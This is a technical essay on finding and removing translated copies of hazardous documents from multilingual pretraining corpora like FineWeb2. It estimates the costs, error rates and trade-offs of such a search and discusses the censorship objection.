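A developer could train a model to make the distinction it needs. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025) describes how to adapt an existing embedding model with 130,436 short examples. Each example contrasts a correct translation with either an incomplete translation or one in which a nearby sentence from the same article replaces the correct sentence. The examples with replaced sentences are what a search for copies needs. The examples with incomplete translations could make the search worse, because they teach the model to reject partial translations, and half a hazardous protocol may still be worth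 removing.

### Long documents

LaBSE reads at most 512 tokens at a time, fewer than many protocols contain. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) lists higher limits for two newer models, 8,192 tokens for mmBERT and 40,960 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Even most patents would fit within Qwen3-Embedding-4B's limit.

A model can produce a poor embedding of a document even when the whole document fits in its input. When El-Kishky and colleagues gave LASER whole pages, they found only 20% of the known translations in well-resourced languages, compared with 41% when they averaged the embeddings of separate sentences. Giving more weight to long sentences and less to text repeated across the site raised this to 49%. They suspected that menus and other standard text at the top of a page dominated the whole-page embeddings. LASER was an older type of model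 trained on single sentences, so newer models may do better.

Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, found a related weakness in recent models. They changed one detail of an English text, for example by adding a "not" or swapping who did what to whom, and checked whether the model rated the original as closer to a translation than the altered text was. No model was always right, and accuracy fell by about 15% from single sentences to paragraphs. One changed sentence has less effect on the embedding of a longer text.

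This partly helps a removal search, because a copy with one mistranslated step should still be close to its original. But a single embedding for a long page also makes a short copied passage hard to find. *ACADATA* (2025) describes a compromise for academic texts. It splits each text into overlapping windows of whole sentences that fit into LaBSE, then combines the window embeddings into one, with weights that correct for the overlap. Keeping the windows separate may be better for removal, because a protocol copied into the middle of a long page can then still match.

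### Small languages

The *ALEE* tests cover more than 275 languages. Models tended to be more accurate in languages with more web text, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on one set of translations and 0.73 on another. They also did worse on languages whose words they split into many small pieces.

OmniSONAR has narrowed this gap, but its error rate of 3.9% across 1,560 languages was measured on the Bible, a text with many translations and a distinctive style. On a test of 38 African languages, the model picked the wrong English sentence 22.3% of the time. Developers most need the search to work in small languages, because machine translations make up a large part of the web in many of them.

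If an embedding search finds a Spanish copy of the bread protocol on a mirror, the developer can change the language code in its address and look for the Yoruba copy in the corpus. This works without a Yoruba embedding if the mirror's operator named the pages consistently.

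## Searching FineWeb2 for copies of known documents: method and cost

FineWeb2 is a realistic corpus for planning a search for translated copies, and anyone can download it. It holds 5 billion documents in 1,868 combinations of language and script. A developer would normally train on it together with FineWeb, its English counterpart. An English-only filter would remove documents only from FineWeb.

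### Deduplication one language at a time

FineWeb2's deduplication can't link the two corpora because Penedo and colleagues ran MinHash "globally per language", meaning across all 96 snapshots but within a single language. They treat each script separately, so MinHash presumably didn't compare Serbian in Cyrillic with Serbian in Latin script either.

Removal is easier within a language because MinHash has already merged near-identical copies, such as Spanish copies from different mirrors. Deleting the remaining copy also prevents it from being repeated in training.

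Other recent corpora were also deduplicated only within each language. For HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues removed near-duplicates across all crawls in most languages, but only within each crawl for English, Russian and Chinese, to save computation. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) merged several public corpora and removed the duplicates between them, one language at a time. Dayyán O'Brien and colleagues searched a pretraining corpus for translations in order to collect them, so they switched MinHash off and kept near-duplicates. No pipeline published in 2025 or 2026 seems to deduplicate a whole pretraining corpus across languages.

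The nearest example, *mR3* (2025), is far smaller. It presents a set of multilingual models for grading answers. To remove questions from one test collection that also appeared, perhaps in translation, in another, *mR3* compared embeddings and used a similarity cut-off of 0.7, chosen after inspecting Chinese questions from both collections. Between different languages, often no pair reached 0.7, so it took the 20 closest pairs instead. A cut-off that works within one language may therefore be too strict across two. *mR3* removed between 70 and 270 questions per language.

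Merging corpora can also undo a removal. When Alrashed and Orabona merged FineWeb2's Arabic documents with six other Arabic collections, only 56% of the FineWeb2 documents remained, largely because the rest had near-duplicates elsewhere. A developer who deletes an Arabic copy from FineWeb2 could therefore get it back with the next corpus it adds. Alrashed and Orabona also recommend favouring documents retained in several corpora, as a sign of quality, which could favour a widely mirrored translation.

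Developers may come to want cross-language deduplication for reasons unrelated to safety. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) translated 1,000 English web texts into Chinese, French and German and calculated how each version would change a model's parameters in training. In weaker models, a text and its translation often changed the parameters in ways no more alike than two unrelated English texts did. In more capable models, the changes were clearly more alike. A translation becomes more like an exact repeat as models improve, and repeats add little to training. This is also indirect evidence that large models learn more from translated copies than the small models in Gaber and colleagues' experiments did, though Kazdan and colleagues did not test what the models could then recall.

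### Starting from a list of removed documents

A developer cleaning up after a filter needs to find only the copies of documents it has already removed, and it still has the original text. This is a narrower search than the ones by Google and Facebook, which were trying to find every translation pair on the web.

Knowing which documents were removed makes the search much smaller. Oepen and colleagues count about 24 billion English documents in FineWeb. Matching all of them with FineWeb2's 5 billion would require 1.2×10²⁰ comparisons. Matching only 10,000 removed documents would require 5×10¹³, or 2.4 million times fewer.

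### How plagiarism checkers cross languages

Universities have a similar problem with students who translate someone else's work and hand it in as their own. A plagiarism checker searches a large collection for the sources of one suspicious document, while removal starts with the source and searches for copies. Both searches start from a small, known set of documents.

Ordinary plagiarism checkers fail to match translations to their originals. *A Survey of Plagiarism Detection Systems* (2022) tested several with texts translated between English, French and Arabic, and none found a source in its original language. They did find some of the translated passages. One Arabic Wikipedia page used in the tests turned out to be a translation of the English page, so a checker that compares text only within one language may still find another translation of the same text.

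Bakhteev, Ogaltsov and colleagues (2019), in *CrossLang*, describe a system that does cross languages. They built it for Antiplagiat, a checker that most Russian universities use, to find passages in Russian documents that come from English sources. It works in three steps:

1. Translate the Russian document into English.
2. Retrieve English documents that share shingles with the translation.
3. Split both texts into phrases, turn each phrase into an embedding, and report pairs with a similarity above 0.6.

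By then, a student's text has been translated from English to Russian and back, and it rarely keeps its original wording. CrossLang therefore replaces words with classes in the second step. Bakhteev and colleagues sorted 777,000 English words into 30,000 classes of similar meaning. For example, "beer", "ale" and "lager" share one class, and "excellent" and "outstanding" share another. The system also drops very common words and ignores word order within a shingle. "An excellent beer" and "the outstanding ale" then count as the same shingle.

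To test CrossLang, the team replaced 20% to 80% of the sentences in Russian Wikipedia articles with machine-translated sentences from a collection of 100,000 English articles. CrossLang's precision was 0.83 and its recall was 0.79. These figures measure how much of the copied text the system marked, so they aren't directly comparable with the shares of documents found in earlier tests.

In *A Simple and Effective Method of Cross-Lingual Plagiarism Detection*, Avetisyan, Malajyan and colleagues (2023) look for translated text without translating the documents themselves. They use a thesaurus that links words in many languages to shared concepts, much like the "multi-lingual concordance" that Broder and colleagues suggested. A search engine ranks passages by the concepts they share with a suspicious sentence and returns the top 50. A multilingual language model then compares the sentences in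 their original languages to determine whether one is a translation of the other.

Most words have several meanings, as *masa* does. Avetisyan and colleagues tried keeping only the most common meaning of each English word. In a trial with 10,000 English documents and 316 Russian ones, the first 50 results then included 90% of the relevant documents, compared with 83% when they kept every meaning. The thesaurus had large gaps, and without extra words from Google Translate the figure was only 43%.

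Their main test used 120,000 English texts and 400 suspicious texts in each of five languages:

| Language | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| French | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Armenian | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| German | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The method performed worst on German, although German has far more web text than Armenian. Avetisyan and colleagues suspect that compound words are the reason. For example, *Sauerteigführung* means the management of a sourdough, but a thesaurus that lists "sour", "dough" and "management" separately has no entry for it. Technical German has many such words, so this method could work poorly on German laboratory protocols.

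FineWeb2 is about 40,000 times larger than the collection in this test. CrossLang's working version searched 30 million web documents, less than a hundredth of FineWeb2, and could check up to 100 documents a minute on a machine with eight graphics processors. At that rate, checking every FineWeb2 page as a suspicious document would take the machine 95 years, so a developer should use the two-stage design without translating every page.

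### Translated papers and theses

CrossLang ran on Antiplagiat's real traffic from May to July 2018, when Russian students take their exams. In some 70,000 of about 1.5 million checks (nearly 5%), it attributed more than 5% of the text to English sources. Bakhteev and colleagues call the figure preliminary. Some matches were stock phrases such as "This work represents", and some students had probably copied an existing Russian translation instead of translating the English themselves.

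The figure was lower for graduation theses from European universities. In *Cross-language plagiarism detection*, Bakhteev, Chekhovich and colleagues (2021) checked 10,202 documents with a newer system that uses LaBSE embeddings. They found a significant amount of translated text in 103 of them, or 1%. They too call their results preliminary.

Published papers have the same problem, often with text translated from Russian into English. Dissernet, a volunteer network that investigates academic fraud, traced authors with a record of misconduct to journals that print almost anything for a fee. *Plagiarism and Publication Fraud Revealed by Dissernet*, by Melikhova, Rostovtsev and Vlassov, reports that 94 such journals contained 259 papers with text translated from Russian sources. Anna Abalkina, who worked on the investigation, says in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Unethical Practices in Research and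 Publishing* (2021) that 174 of the papers were word-for-word translations without credit. The other 85 were translations of papers by some of the same authors, with new names added.

The investigators looked where they expected fraud, so the 259 papers can't be used to estimate a rate for science in general. They show, however, that the English version isn't always the original. If a hazard filter removed one of these English papers, the Russian source would stay in the corpus. A search that starts from the English text would find that source just as it finds a translated copy, because similarity doesn't depend on which text came first.

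### What encoding five billion pages would cost

An embedding search has to turn every page into numbers once. A common rule of thumb is that a neural network needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. Suppose the developer uses a model with 300 million parameters and gives it the first 512 tokens of each page:

$$2 \times (3 \times 10^{8}) \times (5 \times 10^{9} \times 512) \approx 1.5 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations}$$

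An H100, a graphics processor widely used for training, can do about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its advertised peak. At that rate, the encoding would take 3.8 million seconds, or about 1,100 hours, on one processor. A cluster of 100 could finish in about 11 hours.

The figure of 5 billion documents comes from Penedo and colleagues. The limit of 512 tokens per document is a compromise, because Oepen and colleagues put the average FineWeb2 document at 976 tokens. Many pages are shorter than 512 tokens, so the estimate is a little too high for this task. However, the search would skip a protocol in the second half of a long page. Encoding all 4.9 trillion tokens would take about 2,000 hours. The model size is realistic, because Kazdan and colleagues encoded 192 million documents with EmbeddingGemma, which has about 300 million parameters. Part of such a model is a table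 of word pieces that needs very little arithmetic, so the rule overstates the computation somewhat.

The weakest input to the calculation is the assumption that one processor reads about 670,000 tokens a second. Alrashed and Orabona consider 10,000 tokens a second efficient for scoring text with a neural network. At that speed, the same job would take 71,000 hours. They don't give a model size, and a larger model would explain much of the gap, but software that supplies data to the processor inefficiently can also waste most of its capacity. A developer should time its encoder on a few million pages before trusting either figure.

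At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, the search would cost $2,200 to $142,000. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would take about 2.9 million hours at the same processor speed, so even the slow version would add less than 3% to the training compute. For a model the size of those in Deep Ignorance, the fast version would add about 7%, eight times the share that the English filter took.

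*FineWeb2-embedded*, published by a machine-learning laboratory at the Swiss university EPFL, already provides embeddings for 20 languages, including Russian, Chinese and German, in 28.3 terabytes of FineWeb2 data. A developer would first have to check that these embeddings place translations of the same text close together, because the chemical patent tests showed that a model can work well within each language but be nearly useless across languages.

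Once the embeddings exist, comparing them with known documents costs very little. These estimates assume 768 numbers per document and the same processor speed:

| Task | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the first 512 tokens of every page | 1.5×10²¹ | 1,100 |
| Encode every page in full | 2.9×10²¹ | 2,000 |
| Compare 10,000 removed documents with every page | 7.7×10¹⁶ | 0.05 |
| Compare 3.9 million removed documents with every page | 3.0×10¹⁹ | 21 |
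| Compare all 24 billion FineWeb documents with every page | 1.8×10²³ | 128,000 |

The comparison in the third row would take about three minutes, and reading the embeddings from disk would probably take longer. The next row uses 3.9 million documents, the number that the most lenient filter in Deep Ignorance removed, and would still take less than a day. A developer can therefore compare every removed document with every page exactly, without losing the matches that a compressed index would miss.

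Storage depends on how much of each embedding the developer keeps:

| Bytes per document | What they hold | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | A compressed code, about the size used in CCMatrix | 320 GB |
| 128 | The first 128 numbers, one byte each | 640 GB |
| 768 | All 768 numbers, one byte each | 3.84 TB |
| 3,072 | All 768 numbers at full precision | 15.4 TB |

The smallest version fits in the memory of one large server. Embeddings can be cut to their first 128 numbers because EmbeddingGemma's designers trained it so that those numbers work as a rougher embedding on their own. In Kazdan and colleagues' tests, though, shorter embeddings brought documents close to one another sooner, which means more false matches. Keeping several embeddings for each long page would multiply all these totals.

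### One false alarm in a million

If the search wrongly flags one innocent page in a million, it flags 5,000 pages of FineWeb2. Whether that is a lot depends on how many true copies there are. Let *T* be the number of true copies, *r* the share of them that the search finds, *N* the number of pages and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rT}{rT + fN}$$

In the next table, we assume the search finds 70% of the copies. The figure of 480 copies comes from the invented bread example, with 10,000 removed documents. The figure of 185,000 comes from applying the same invented rate to the documents removed by the most lenient filter in Deep Ignorance.

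| True copies in the corpus | Precision, one false alarm per million pages | Precision, one per 100 million pages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 58% |
| 480 | 6% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 58% | 99% |
| 185,000 | 96% | over 99.9% |

If there were 480 copies, about 15 of every 16 flagged pages would be false positives. Deleting all 5,336 flagged pages would still remove only about one page in a million from the corpus, with no noticeable effect on the model. Low precision matters more if someone uses the flagged pages as evidence, for example to count the translated copies.

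In the table, *f* is the chance that a page that isn't a copy resembles any of the removed documents, not the chance per comparison. If the rate were one in a million per comparison, a page compared with 10,000 documents would have a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the search would wrongly flag 50 million pages. Keeping false alarms to 5,000 would require a rate of one in ten billion per comparison.

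None of the plagiarism tests could detect error rates that small. To show with 95% confidence that the search flags fewer than one in a million pages that aren't copies, a developer would have to run about three million such pages through it without a false alarm. The sample should include many pages on the same subjects as the removed documents, since those are the most likely to be flagged by mistake.

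Larger collections also contain closer lookalikes. When Kazdan and colleagues searched samples of up to 100 million English documents, the typical distance from a document to its nearest neighbour shrank steadily as the samples grew, then much faster beyond about 10 million documents. The corpus had already been deduplicated, so the nearest neighbours were mostly texts with similar content in different words. In a collection of billions, such lookalikes could crowd out the true copy if a method passes on only the best 50 candidates, as the one used by Avetisyan and colleagues does. Accepting everything above a fixed similarity avoids this but leaves more candidates to check.

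A close comparison can then reject most of the false alarms. If it rejected 99% of them, the right-hand column of the table would apply instead of the middle one. That rate may be optimistic for single sentences, because the pages that reach this stage are the hard cases. On sentence pairs chosen to be near-paraphrases, Avetisyan and colleagues' classifier had a precision of only 0.70 to 0.74. But a protocol has dozens of sentences, and an unrelated protocol is unlikely to match most of them in the same order.

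### Translating the corpus into English instead

A developer could also translate all of FineWeb2 into English and run the English filter on the translations. This would catch hazardous text first written in Spanish, as well as rewritten versions that differ too much from the removed documents for a search to find.

Translating every page would take far more compute than encoding it, because a translation model has to read each token and write about as many again. With Gemma3 27B, the model that Hugging Face used for its FineTranslations dataset, the rule of thumb gives 5.3×10²³ operations, or about 370,000 H100 hours. That is about 180 times the compute needed to encode every page in full, and writing text usually uses a processor less efficiently than reading it. A translation model with 300 million parameters would need only about 4,000 hours. Its translations would be rougher, but Google's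 experience in 2010 suggests that rough translations are often good enough for finding copies. They may be less suitable for an English word list, which needs accurate technical terms.

FineTranslations, which has more than a trillion tokens according to InfoQ, has already supplied part of this translation. With Oepen and colleagues' token counts, and assuming that both teams count tokens in roughly the same way, its limit of 50 billion tokens per language works out as follows:

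| Language | Tokens in FineWeb2 | Largest share the dataset can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 329 billion | 15% |
| French | 292 billion | 17% |
| Czech | 67 billion | 75% |
| Norwegian | 53 billion | 94% |
| Finnish | 48 billion | 100% |

Where Hugging Face had quality classifiers, it used them to select pages, so a clear technical explanation may have been more likely than the average page to be included.

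Many of the smallest languages are missing because Hugging Face left out any language in which Bible and Wikipedia pages make up half or more of the text. Penedo and colleagues found that such pages make up more than half of the documents for 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language and script combinations. That leaves about 550, which fits InfoQ's figure of more than 500 languages.

The developer could also translate the removed documents and search for similar pages within each language, as the plagiarism checkers found Arabic text through an existing Arabic translation. Translating 10,000 documents of average length into 20 languages with Gemma3 27B would take about 15 hours on one H100. MinHash would miss many of the matches, as it would with two translations of one patent, but word classes like those in CrossLang should find more.

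### Filtering before translating

The search described so far is for translated copies that other people put on the web. Developers who make their own translations can avoid having to search them by removing the documents from the English corpus before translating it.

*Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* describes TransWebEdu, a 1.7-trillion-token machine translation of FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, into nine languages. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on it matched or beat Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models of similar size on tests in languages other than English, using about a tenth of the training data or less. Results like this give other developers a good reason to train on translations. A separate OPUS release, *transweb-edu v1syn*, contains part of FineWeb-Edu in 37 languages, totaling 962.5 billion tokens.

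Suppose FineWeb-Edu contained 1,000 documents that an English hazard filter should remove, and the filter missed 2% of them. If the developer filters before translating into nine languages, 20 English documents and 180 translations remain. If the developer translates first and then filters only the English text, the same 20 English documents remain, along with all 9,000 translations.

Filtering first also has a weakness, because translation multiplies the filter's mistakes. Each of those 20 documents now appears in ten languages, and a better filter won't remove them from copies of the translated corpus that people have already downloaded. Source links like those in *MultiSynt/MT* would at least let users delete all ten versions together.

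### Small languages and rewritten copies

Removing the pages that a search flags as copies could also remove some of a small language's legitimate science. FineWeb2 has about 1.6 million Basque documents. If the 5,000 false alarms were spread evenly over the corpus, Basque would lose one or two pages. Embeddings tend to be less accurate in smaller languages, though, and if the false-alarm rate were 100 times higher in Basque, it would lose 160 pages, probably concentrated in the fields that the filter targets. If the target were bread, those pages could include much of the existing Basque writing on fermentation.

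A multilingual word list would do much more damage than a search. The list in Deep Ignorance removed 8.42% of the main English training set, and the same share of the Basque documents would be about 135,000. The loss from a search is also easier to repair, because a Basque speaker can read 160 pages in a few days and put back the harmless ones. Even this review may be difficult for some of FineWeb2's languages, since only 203 of the 1,868 language-script combinations have 10,000 documents or more.

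A true copy of a removed document is a different case. The developer has already decided that the English text is too dangerous to keep, and the Basque version contains the same information. The objection that removing the copy harms science too much would also apply to the English filter.

The search is less reliable when someone has copied only part of a document or rewritten it. CrossLang's results on a standard English test give some idea of how much less. Bakhteev and colleagues ran it without the translation step, and 98% of the copied passages in the test had been altered. It found 76% of the copied text with a precision of 0.94, while the best earlier method found 70%. The test had only about 11,000 source documents, and its alterations may not resemble those on real websites.

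This kind of search won't find a Spanish textbook that explains the same technique independently. To find one, the developer would need a hazard filter that works in Spanish. The two methods can miss different documents because the search depends on having the English original, while the filter depends on recognising the subject. The developer could also use the Spanish copies found by the search as training examples to improve the filter.

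### The censorship objection

A tool that deletes every translation of a given document could also remove a banned news report. Ball and Hackemann (2026) make a broader version of this objection in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. They argue that methods for making models safe are neutral tools, and that whoever controls a model decides what counts as harmful. They discuss pretraining filters, later training, and controls on a running model. Filtering takes the most computing power and expertise, but it is also the most thorough, because a model can't repeat information missing from its training data unless someone supplies it later.

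They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* article on Chinese companies that filter out "problematic" information and compile lists of forbidden keywords. They also cite studies in which Western models censored themselves when questioned in Simplified Chinese. They attribute this self-censorship to the Chinese government's influence over the Chinese text available for training, since the models' developers had not necessarily intended it.

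Cross-language search would make such censorship more thorough. A government that suppresses an article in Chinese may leave an English translation on the web, where a model can still learn from it, just as a model can learn a hazardous protocol from a translation after the original is removed. With a list of banned articles and the method described above, a company could find translations of those articles too.

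But a censor with access to a training corpus hardly needs help from hazard researchers. The embedding models and search libraries are public, and Antiplagiat was already running a similar search across two languages in 2018. The search would cost an estimated few thousand dollars, which a government can easily afford. Leaving the gap open would do little to protect banned articles, and hazardous copies would stay in the corpora of developers who want to remove them.

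Deciding who should check the list is harder. Ball and Hackemann ask for better auditing, competition between models, public education and more reflection among researchers about misuse, not an end to alignment research. Auditing is difficult here because a public list of hazardous documents would help people find them. A developer could show the list to an outside auditor in confidence and publish how many documents it removed in each language and on which subjects. The auditor could run the same search with a sample of political articles to see whether this corpus is missing copies that other corpora contain.
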